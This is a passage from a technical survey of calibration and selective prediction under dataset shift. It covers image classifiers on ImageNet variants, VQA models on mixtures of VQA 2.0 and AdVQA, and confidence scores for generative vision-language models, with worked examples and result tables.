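A temperature or threshold suits the data used to fit it. On unfamiliar images, accuracy usually falls more than confidence does, so a previously well-calibrated model becomes overconfident.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of ordinary photographs with an average confidence of 0.90, and temperature scaling lowers that average to 0.80. On photographs taken in fog, its accuracy is 50% and its scaled confidence averages 0.68, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points, although the temperature is still right for ordinary photographs. A confidence threshold chosen on ordinary photographs can fail in the same way. If 99% of answers with confidence above 0.95 are right in clear weather but only 90% are right in fog, a user who chose that threshold for an error rate of 1% will get an error rate of 10% in fog.

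### Test sets for unfamiliar data

ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) consists of ImageNet validation images with artificial damage such as fog, snow, motion blur or pixelation, each type at five severities. The labels stay the same, so researchers can measure how accuracy and confidence change as the damage gets worse.

ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure. The change is much milder, but models still make more errors on them than on the original test images. ImageNet-A is harder. It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. This puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage in any comparison with other networks, which make partly different mistakes.

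AdVQA does something similar for visual question answering. Its photographs come from COCO, like those in VQA 2.0, but people wrote the questions to make VQA models fail.

### The 2019 comparison of methods

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. For ImageNet, they trained ResNet-50 networks and tested them on images with 16 types of damage at five intensities. They compared an ordinary network against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and methods that model uncertainty only in the last layer.

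Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the images became more damaged. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undamaged and slightly damaged images, but its ECE rose sharply with further damage. It still did better than no correction on the image benchmarks, but on a dataset of advertising clicks its Brier score was worse than with no correction once the data had changed.

Ensembles had the lowest ECE on heavily damaged images, and dropout also tended to beat temperature scaling. Last-layer methods also average over models, but they did worse than the ordinary network on damaged images. Full variational inference was promising on small images, but Ovadia and colleagues struggled to get it working on ImageNet. IVON has since made this much easier.

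The ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift, and higher accuracy alone lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensembles' advantage came from their larger total size. Doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve accuracy or calibration under moderate to heavy damage, so size is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show whether the ensembles' lower ECE came from better confidence estimates or only from higher accuracy.

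### How much of the rise in ECE is lost accuracy?

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, report figures in which error and ECE rise together. They fitted their corrections on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other half, on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-C. The last column adds accuracy and ECE.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
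| ImageNet | 74.8% | 6.2% | 81.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.3% | 14.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 32.3% | 48.0% | 80.3% |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, and the ECE weights bins by their number of answers, the ECE equals the model's average confidence minus its accuracy. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, accuracy fell by 13.5 points and the ECE rose by 8.3, so under these conditions average confidence fell by 5.2 points. If confidence had not changed, the ECE would have reached 19.7%. The model therefore reduced its confidence by a little over a third of the amount needed to keep the ECE from rising.

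Confidence seems to have hardly fallen on ImageNet-C, partly because of how the experiment was designed. The classifier rejected an image as belonging to none of the 1,000 classes whenever its highest logit was below a threshold, which Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz set to reject 5% of the validation images. Every rejection of an ImageNet image counts as an error with confidence 1, so rejections probably account for about 5 of the 6.2 points of ECE on ordinary images. Damaged images presumably fall below the threshold more often. If the classifier rejected a third of them, those rejections alone would add 33 points to the ECE. The 48% figure therefore overstates how overconfident an ordinary classifier would be.

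### Newer networks can look better calibrated under shift

For several newer networks, ECE falls as images become less familiar. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues tested their six ImageNet networks on 19 types of damage from ImageNet-C, as well as on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. The newer networks' ECE also fell as the artificial damage increased, even though their accuracy dropped.

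These networks start out underconfident, so the usual drift towards overconfidence at first cancels the original error. The example below shows how this can happen, and why temperature scaling can then do harm:

| Images | Accuracy | Original confidence | Gap | Scaled confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | 9 | 86% | 0 |
| Slightly damaged | 78% | 72% | 6 | 81% | 3 |
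| Badly damaged | 60% | 62% | 2 | 72% | 12 |

The original scores look best calibrated on the badly damaged images, but only because the underconfidence seen on ordinary images offsets the overconfidence that damage causes. Scaling removes that underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the overconfidence on damaged images.

Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of image damage and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction. It worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, while it improved the calibration of the older ResNet and ViT on both. More flexible corrections lost their advantage over temperature scaling as damage increased.

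After correction, the newer networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. Their higher accuracy may partly explain this. Architecture is probably not the main cause, because ConvNeXt and BEiT lost the unusual pattern after fine-tuning on photographs of skin lesions. Their ECE then rose with their error rate when the images were damaged, as it does in older networks. Hekler and colleagues suspect that pretraining on huge numbers of similar images produces the robustness seen on ImageNet.

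One possible remedy is to give each image its own temperature. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes a method by Kim and Kwon that does this using the energy of the logits, −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). Lowering every logit by 3 leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy by 3, so energy can indicate that an image matches every class poorly. The method never changes the top answer, and fitting it requires ordinary validation images and a second set of images unrelated to the task.

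Recent results on satellite images suggest that ensembles don't reliably improve calibration either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an ensemble of Prithvi-v2-300 models lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third level of image degradation but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Temperatures fitted on clean images barely changed ECE on degraded ones. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process, which typically becomes less certain farther from its training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. Accuracy was comparable, so this improvement must come mainly from the confidence scores, unlike the ensembles' advantage in 2019.

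### Mixing VQA 2.0 with AdVQA

People who use a VQA system will ask both familiar and unfamiliar questions, so Dancette and colleagues tested models on mixtures of VQA 2.0 and AdVQA questions. They removed AdVQA questions about photographs in the training data, which left 5,008, and added randomly chosen test questions from VQA 2.0. The number added ranged from 45,000, for a mixture with 10% AdVQA, to 2,500, for one with 67%.

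Wieczorek and colleagues used the same mixtures to compare AdamW with variational learning. The table shows accuracy for OFA-Large and coverage at 1% risk for both OFA-Large and BEiT-3 large. The selector is the one trained by learning from peers.

| AdVQA share | OFA accuracy | OFA, highest probability | OFA, selector | BEiT-3, AdamW | BEiT-3, sampled IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8% | 16.3% | 32.9% | 32.2% | 37.3% |
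| 10% | 74.8% | 1.3% | 25.4% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| 33% | 67.8% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 62.9% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 67% | 57.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

Coverage falls much faster than accuracy. When half the questions come from AdVQA, a model that declined all of them and treated the rest as before would keep half its original coverage. For OFA-Large with the selector, that would be 16.5%, but its actual coverage was 3.5%. The rest of the loss comes from confident mistakes on AdVQA, which require a higher threshold for all questions.

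Part of the decline for BEiT-3 comes from the different mix of questions. AdVQA has fewer yes/no questions and more questions about numbers, on which models rarely reach high confidence. If AdamW's coverage of each question type had stayed the same, the change in mix would have lowered its total coverage from 32% to about 27% at the highest AdVQA share, which accounts for about 5 of the 30 points lost.

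How much coverage a model loses depends on more than its accuracy. Dancette and colleagues also mixed VQA 2.0 with VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions that blind people recorded with their phones. OFA-Base was 48.1% accurate on an even mixture with VizWiz and 59.6% accurate on an even mixture with AdVQA. Yet with the peer-trained selector it could answer 11.8% of the VizWiz mixture at 1% risk, and only 4.0% of the AdVQA mixture. VizWiz photographs look different from the training images, which probably makes it easier for the selector to detect when the model is likely to be wrong.

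Dancette and colleagues tried to help the selector recognise unfamiliar questions by giving it a measure of each question's distance from the training data and, separately, by training it on two other VQA datasets. Neither method consistently improved results on AdVQA. Learning from peers also lost its advantage with OFA-Large. In the test mix with the largest share of AdVQA questions, an older selector trained on held-out questions covered 3.0% of questions, compared with 0.1% for the peer-trained one.

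Wieczorek and colleagues found that IVON kept a lower ECE than AdamW as the share of AdVQA data grew. Accuracy fell equally fast with both methods, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain IVON's better calibration.

### When abstaining on everything scores better

The coverage figures above use the best threshold for each mixture. In real use, nobody knows in advance how many questions will be unfamiliar, so the threshold has to be chosen using familiar data.

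Dancette and colleagues set a threshold for a target risk of 1% on VQA 2.0 and applied it to the mixture with 10% AdVQA. OFA-Large with the peer-trained selector then had a risk of 1.47%. If it handled the VQA 2.0 questions as before, it must have answered about 7% of the AdVQA questions and lost nearly a quarter of the credit on those answers. At a target of 5%, the actual risk was 6.3%.

Effective reliability shows when such mistakes outweigh the benefit of answering, since a model that always abstains scores 0. With a penalty of 100 and thresholds chosen on VQA 2.0, the scores were:

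| AdVQA share | OFA-Large, highest probability | OFA-Large, selector | CLIP-ViL, selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3 | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| 10% | −2.5 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| 33% | −26.6 | −12.9 | 3.4 |
| 50% | −40.9 | −29.5 | 0.0 |
| 67% | −56.2 | −44.5 | −0.9 |

Because the threshold is fixed, a model's score on a mixture is the weighted average of its scores on the two datasets. Results on the larger mixtures imply that OFA-Large with the selector scores about −76 on AdVQA alone, so its score on a mixture would reach 0 at an AdVQA share of about 20%. To score −76, the model needs to give answers that earn no credit on only about 0.8% of the questions, or some 40 of the 5,008.

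CLIP-ViL was the least accurate model tested, but its performance dropped the least when a threshold set on familiar questions was applied to unfamiliar ones. Dancette and colleagues observe more generally that the better a model does on familiar questions, the larger this drop is.

### Is an equal loss of coverage a relative gain?

As the share of AdVQA questions rose from 0% to 67%, BEiT-3's coverage at 1% risk fell by 29.6 points with AdamW and 30.8 points with IVON, so neither method was more robust in absolute terms. But IVON answered 1.16 times as many questions as AdamW at 0% AdVQA and 2.5 times as many at 67%. Wieczorek and colleagues see this growing ratio as a reason to believe that variational learning may be fundamentally more robust to unfamiliar data.

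The ratio fairly describes the benefit to a user, since 6.5% coverage is 2.5 times as useful as 2.6% if every answer has the same value. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because it also grows on familiar questions when the risk limit is lowered. On VQA 2.0 alone, IVON's coverage with BEiT-3 large is 1.02 times AdamW's at 5% risk, 1.15 times at 1% and 1.30 times at 0.5%. Some of the ratio's growth on the mixtures may therefore come from low coverage itself.

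The last ratio also depends on few answers. The mixture with 67% AdVQA has about 7,500 questions, so AdamW's 2.6% is about 195 answers. Together, these can lose less than two points of credit, so one or two confident mistakes could change the ratio considerably.

A fairer test would allow AdamW a slightly higher risk so that both methods start at the same coverage on VQA 2.0, then add AdVQA questions while keeping each method's risk level fixed. If IVON kept more of its coverage, higher initial coverage could not be the reason.

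## Vision-language models that write their answers

The VQA models compared so far choose from a fixed list of 3,129 answers, whose probabilities can serve as confidence. A generative vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because it can answer in any words, researchers must construct a confidence score and decide when a written answer counts as right.

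### Wordings, answers and judges

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it writes gives the probability of that exact wording, which can be much lower than the probability of the answer. Synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" split the answer's probability, as they do when a model chooses from a fixed list, but written answers also split it among variants such as "couch" and "a couch".

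In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) define an answer's probability as the total probability of all token sequences that normalise to the same string. This could merge "couch" with "a couch", but not with "sofa". The definition is workable for VQA 2.0, where they say about 89% of answers are a single token. The set of possible captions has no limit, and Sarkar and colleagues point out that a softmax over all of them is not feasible.

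Exact matching, on which VQA accuracy relies, also rejects "It is a red bus" if the annotators wrote "red". *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the language model GPT-3.5 to compare each answer with the ten human ones. For captions, Sarkar and colleagues count a caption as correct if its similarity to the reference caption passes a threshold. Changing the similarity measure raises their AURC from 0.109 to 0.286 for the same COCO captions and confidence scores.

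### Four sources of confidence

The first source is token probability. The product of the token probabilities falls as answers get longer, so many studies take the geometric mean instead. Suppose a model writes an eight-token sentence in which the colour word has a probability of 0.6 and the other seven tokens have 0.999 each. The product is 0.60, but the geometric mean is 0.94, because averaging over the seven predictable tokens obscures the uncertainty about the colour. Another option is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens.

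Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. A related method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and computes

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the probabilities of the two replies.

Measuring agreement requires sampling several answers to the same question from the model's token probabilities. If five out of ten answers are "couch", four are "sofa" and one is "chair", the agreement is 0.5 by exact wording and 0.9 by meaning. Grouping answers by meaning usually requires another language model.

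The fourth source is a separate model that predicts whether an answer is correct, such as the trained selectors described earlier. It can also be an external model that uses only the image and the finished answer, so it can be used with commercial models whose internal values are hidden.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared the training-free methods on twelve open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC and coverage at 20% risk, averaged over the models.

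| Confidence score | Passes | Short answers | One-sentence answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.58, 33% | 0.62, 39% | 0.61, 14% |
| Model checks its own answer | 2 | 0.69, 45% | 0.72, 65% | 0.72, 36% |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62, 32% | 0.60, 19% | 0.56, 8% |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75, 49% | 0.64, 47% | 0.57, 9% |
| Disagreement in meaning, ten samples | 11 | 0.76, 51% | 0.68, 56% | 0.74, 33% |

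The best uncertainty score depends on the length of the answer. Token entropy is almost as good as sampling on short answers and uses less than a fifth of the compute, but it is nearly useless on long ones, presumably because whether a paragraph is right seldom depends on one token. Choosing the score by answer length matched the AUROC of the sampling method over all benchmarks, with two passes instead of eleven. The results for sentences and long answers come from small test sets of 60 to 218 questions.

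Temperature explains the difference between the two entropy rows. Many systems generate answers at a low temperature to make them more predictable. If two tokens have logits 0.5 apart, the likelier one has a probability of 0.62 at temperature 1 and 0.993 at temperature 0.1, so almost every choice looks certain at the lower temperature. This may also help explain why token scores do poorly in other studies. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, found them weak on A-OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and found that sampling methods did best there.

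None of these scores comes close to ranking answers perfectly. A model with 62% accuracy, the average on the short questions, could answer 77.5% of them at 20% risk if every right answer ranked above every wrong one. The best method answered 51% at that risk. The 20% limit is also far looser than the 1% common in studies of VQA 2.0.

Reasoning before answering makes token probability less useful as a measure of confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning concludes that a length is 3 inches when it is actually 2. The final "3" is easy to predict from that reasoning, so it gets a high probability even though it is wrong. In the paper's tests, reasoning usually raised accuracy but made token scores worse at ranking answers, while agreement among samples remained reliable. AUGRC improved on two benchmarks even though the ranking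 got worse, because it also rewards accuracy. Differences in accuracy can therefore make comparisons of uncertainty scores misleading, as in the ranking reversals among language models described earlier.

### Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 VQA questions

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, reports the most extreme published result on VQA 2.0. Erol tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 validation questions with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Mean confidence was 0.999, but accuracy was 55.6%. All the answers fell into the top confidence bin, from 0.9 to 1, so the ECE is the difference between the two, 0.999 − 0.556 = 0.443.

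Erol concludes that the confidence is effectively constant and that no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.95 would accept nearly every answer, but a single bin doesn't show how the scores are ordered inside it. If right answers tended to score 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.998, a very high threshold could still separate many of them. AUROC would detect this difference, but ECE can't.

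Other work suggests that the model's token probabilities carry some information about whether its answers are correct. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC for the same model's token entropy of 0.60 on OK-VQA, another set of knowledge questions, and 0.64 on VizWiz. Both are weak but better than chance. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, sorted the model's answers into confident and unconfident ones. On three datasets, sorting by a threshold on token probabilities matched whether the answers were correct more often than sorting by the model's stated confidence did.

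Erol suggests that the saturation may come partly from short answers with one dominant token, but the published examples are full sentences, so this explanation seems incomplete. Predictable filler words cannot explain it either, because the token probabilities in a 15-token answer with a geometric mean of 0.999 still multiply to 0.985. The software may also have divided the logits by a low temperature before reporting probabilities. Recomputing the probabilities at temperature 1 would test this.

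### How much of the error comes from matching?

The accuracy of 55.6% is also doubtful. Erol counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it, after normalisation. Erol used one reference answer per question instead of ten human answers, so an answer that would earn full credit under VQA accuracy could count as wrong.

The rule can reject correct answers written as full sentences. If the reference is "yes", the sentence "The boats are seaworthy" fails because it doesn't contain that word. The rule can also accept wrong answers when the reference is "no", because "not" and "snow" contain those letters. In one published example, the model was asked whether some boats were seaworthy and replied that the image didn't show enough to tell. This counted as an error because the reference was "yes". In another, the model made a plain mistake, answering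 that there were two wheels when the reference was six.

Erol had GPT-4o, a language model, classify 100 of the vision-language model's errors from the text alone. GPT-4o put 22 of them under "other", but its instructions described every case as an error and offered no category for acceptable answers. The exercise therefore doesn't show how many of the answers marked wrong were right.

Strict matching is unlikely to explain all the overconfidence. If half of the answers marked wrong were acceptable, accuracy would be 77.8%, close to that of the best VQA models with fixed answer lists, but the ECE would still be about 0.22. The ECE would fall below 0.05 only if almost nine in ten of the answers marked wrong were acceptable.

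The same test shows how much a lenient scoring rule can raise a model's measured accuracy and lower its calibration error. A caption of a COCO photograph counted as correct if it shared at least one content word with the reference. Mean confidence was 0.998, almost the same as before, but accuracy was 91.1% and the ECE only 0.087.

SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model in the same study, had an accuracy of 47.8% on the VQA questions and an ECE of 0.228. Its confidence varied but was not very useful for predicting which answers were correct. Accuracy stayed between 42% and 50% as confidence rose from 0.4 to 0.9, and reached 72% only among the 144 answers with confidence above 0.9.

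### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A model can misread a chart, or read it correctly and then make an arithmetic error. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state a visual confidence v and a reasoning confidence r, and combined them by the harmonic mean:

confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

With v = 0.9 and r = 0.3, the result is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6, because the harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller number.

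The training uses reinforcement learning, which samples several outputs for each problem and makes those with higher rewards more likely. Leaving out the weights on its three parts, the reward is

correct − (confidence − correct)² − (v − s)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and s is an estimate of how well the model has seen the image. The middle term is a Brier score. A wrong answer with confidence 0.8 loses 0.64 there, and one with confidence 0.2 loses only 0.04.

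No dataset has labels for whether a model's description of an image is right, so s has to come from the model. Xiao and colleagues hide 80% of the image at random and measure how much the token probabilities of the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They combine this change with the entropy of the tokens, so that s is high when the description depends on the image and its tokens have low entropy. When an answer is wrong, training also penalises the visually uncertain parts of the description slightly more.

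They trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 12,000 problems and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly mathematical ones:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| | Strongest rival method | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| | Strongest rival method | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
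| | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

For the smaller model, the rival method is RLCR, which rewards accuracy and a single calibrated confidence. RLCR accounts for most of the gain over the untrained model. Compared with RLCR, VL-Calibration raised accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered ECE by 0.069. If confidence had not changed, the higher accuracy would have lowered an overconfident model's ECE by only about 0.023, so most of the improvement in ECE must come from changes in the confidence scores.

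Splitting RLCR's confidence into two numbers without rewarding the visual one barely reduced the ECE, from 0.167 to 0.164. The estimate of visual certainty lowered it to 0.121, and the extra penalty on uncertain descriptions lowered it to 0.098.

VQA 2.0 is not among the benchmarks. The closest is probably A-OKVQA, which also asks about everyday photographs. Calibration hardly changed there, with ECE going from 0.022 to 0.017 for the smaller model and from 0.057 to 0.059 for the larger one. Ranking improved, with AUROC rising from 0.584 to 0.695 for the smaller model and from 0.642 to 0.691 for the larger one.

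### Does stated confidence depend on the reasoning?

In September 2026, Yang, Han and colleagues reported in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that a model's stated confidence depends little on the text before it, even after this training. They replaced one part of a model's output with a different version, kept the rest, and compared the probabilities the model gave each possible confidence score before and after the change. The table shows how often these probabilities stayed nearly the same across four mathematical benchmarks.

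| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

They also blocked the model's access to its own reasoning. Its confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the reasoning, but rose again when they hid all of it. Confidence also did not fall consistently after the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

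Some of this insensitivity may be reasonable. Two wrong answers should both get low confidence, so swapping one for the other should change little. The model also still receives the image, so ignoring a false description of it may be correct.

Yang and colleagues also compared the models' confidence in responses with sound reasoning and in versions with an error inserted into the reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence in the sound versions was higher by an average of only 0.053 for the smaller calibrated model and 0.065 for the larger one, compared with 0.059 and 0.084 before calibration. But the faulty versions kept the correct final answer, so high confidence in that answer was still justified. The test therefore shows that confidence is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, but it doesn't measure how well confidence predicts whether the answer is right.

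The two studies are compatible. When Xiao and colleagues removed the images from one set of mathematical problems, the average confidence of their trained 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.83 to 0.22. Without the training, it fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The trained model's confidence evidently depends on whether there is an image, even if it depends little on the written description. The model may have learned which kinds of problem it usually gets right. That would be enough for a low ECE and a useful ranking on similar problems, but it could fail on unfamiliar ones, and high confidence would not be evidence that the model had checked its work.

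### Gathering more evidence before abstaining

Srinivasan and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 with ReCoVERR, a procedure that tries to verify a doubtful answer before rejecting it. In their example, a model says with low confidence that a floor has tiles of two colours. Asked which colours, it confidently says red and white, which supports the first answer. The procedure works as follows:

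1. Accept the answer if its confidence is above the usual threshold.
2. Otherwise, collect descriptions of the image from other vision models and have a language model write follow-up questions.
3. Keep the replies whose confidence is at least 1 minus the permitted risk.
4. Of these, use only the relevant ones. A reply is relevant if replacing it with its opposite would change how strongly it supports the original answer.
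5. Accept the answer if the evidence supports it with a probability of at least 0.9, and abstain after ten rounds of questions without success.

On 1,000 VQA 2.0 questions with a permitted risk of 10%, ReCoVERR increased coverage for every model, but its risk exceeded the limit each time. The last column, calculated from the other four, shows the error rate among the answers ReCoVERR added.

| Model | Coverage, threshold only | Risk | Coverage, ReCoVERR | Risk | Errors among added answers |
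|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, recalibrated | 15.5% | 7.7% | 29.7% | 11.8% | 16% |
| InstructBLIP, recalibrated | 41.1% | 10.3% | 45.8% | 11.0% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 62.3% | 10.4% | 67.9% | 11.8% | 27% |

Some of the extra coverage therefore comes from accepting more risk. A fairer comparison would lower the ordinary threshold until its risk matched ReCoVERR's. For BLIP2, the descriptions from other vision models raised coverage to 27.9% before any follow-up questions, so the questions added less than two percentage points.

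On A-OKVQA with a risk limit of 20%, ReCoVERR raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 59.3% to 72.7% at a risk of 19.5%. The ordinary threshold gave a risk of only 16.5%, so a looser threshold could also have raised coverage within the limit.

### Comparing an answer with stored examples

Sarkar and colleagues' method, introduced earlier for classification, also works on captions written by another model. It compares the proposed caption with the averaged captions of similar stored images. Captions have no fixed list of alternatives, so the method creates them by replacing nouns. If "a girl walking a dog" fits barely better than "a girl walking a cat", the confidence score is low.

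For captions that Qwen2.5-VL wrote for COCO photographs, this method had an AURC of 0.066, compared with 0.102 for matching the image and caption directly. The stored examples have to suit the task. In a test on pet breeds, the AURC was 0.169 without stored examples. Pictures of pets lowered it to 0.076, but pictures of flowers raised it to 0.228. The method has not been tried on VQA 2.0, where one-word answers would give it less text to compare.

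### Which metrics still apply

Most measures of abstention also work for models that write their answers, but measures that use the probabilities of all possible answers do not. The abstention measures that work require only a score for each answer and a judgement of whether it is right.

| Metric | For generated answers |
|---|---|
| Risk, coverage, C@R, AURC, AUGRC, AUROC | Unchanged, once each answer has a score and a judgement |
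| Effective reliability | Unchanged, once a rule sets the credit for each answer |
| ECE of the given answer | Unchanged for scores meant as probabilities; entropy and similarity scores need conversion first |
| Brier score | Usable for whether the given answer is right, but not over all classes |
| NLL | Needs a new definition, such as the total probability of all acceptable wordings |
| Class-wise and full calibration | No direct equivalent without a fixed set of answers |
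| VQA accuracy | Needs short answers in the annotators' format, or a judge |

Seifi and colleagues convert their scores by fitting a curve from score to error rate on up to 60 questions from each benchmark before computing the ECE. One could also use the original metrics again by having the model score every answer on a fixed list, such as the 3,129 for VQA 2.0 or the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and normalising the scores. That takes more computation and prevents the model from answering in other words.

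Every metric in the table also depends on the accuracy of the matching rule or judge, and this accuracy matters most at low risk. Chen and colleagues had two researchers check string matching on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. At an accuracy of about 82%, this still means that verdicts differ on roughly 1.5% of the answers, which is more than the total error allowed when risk must stay below 1%.
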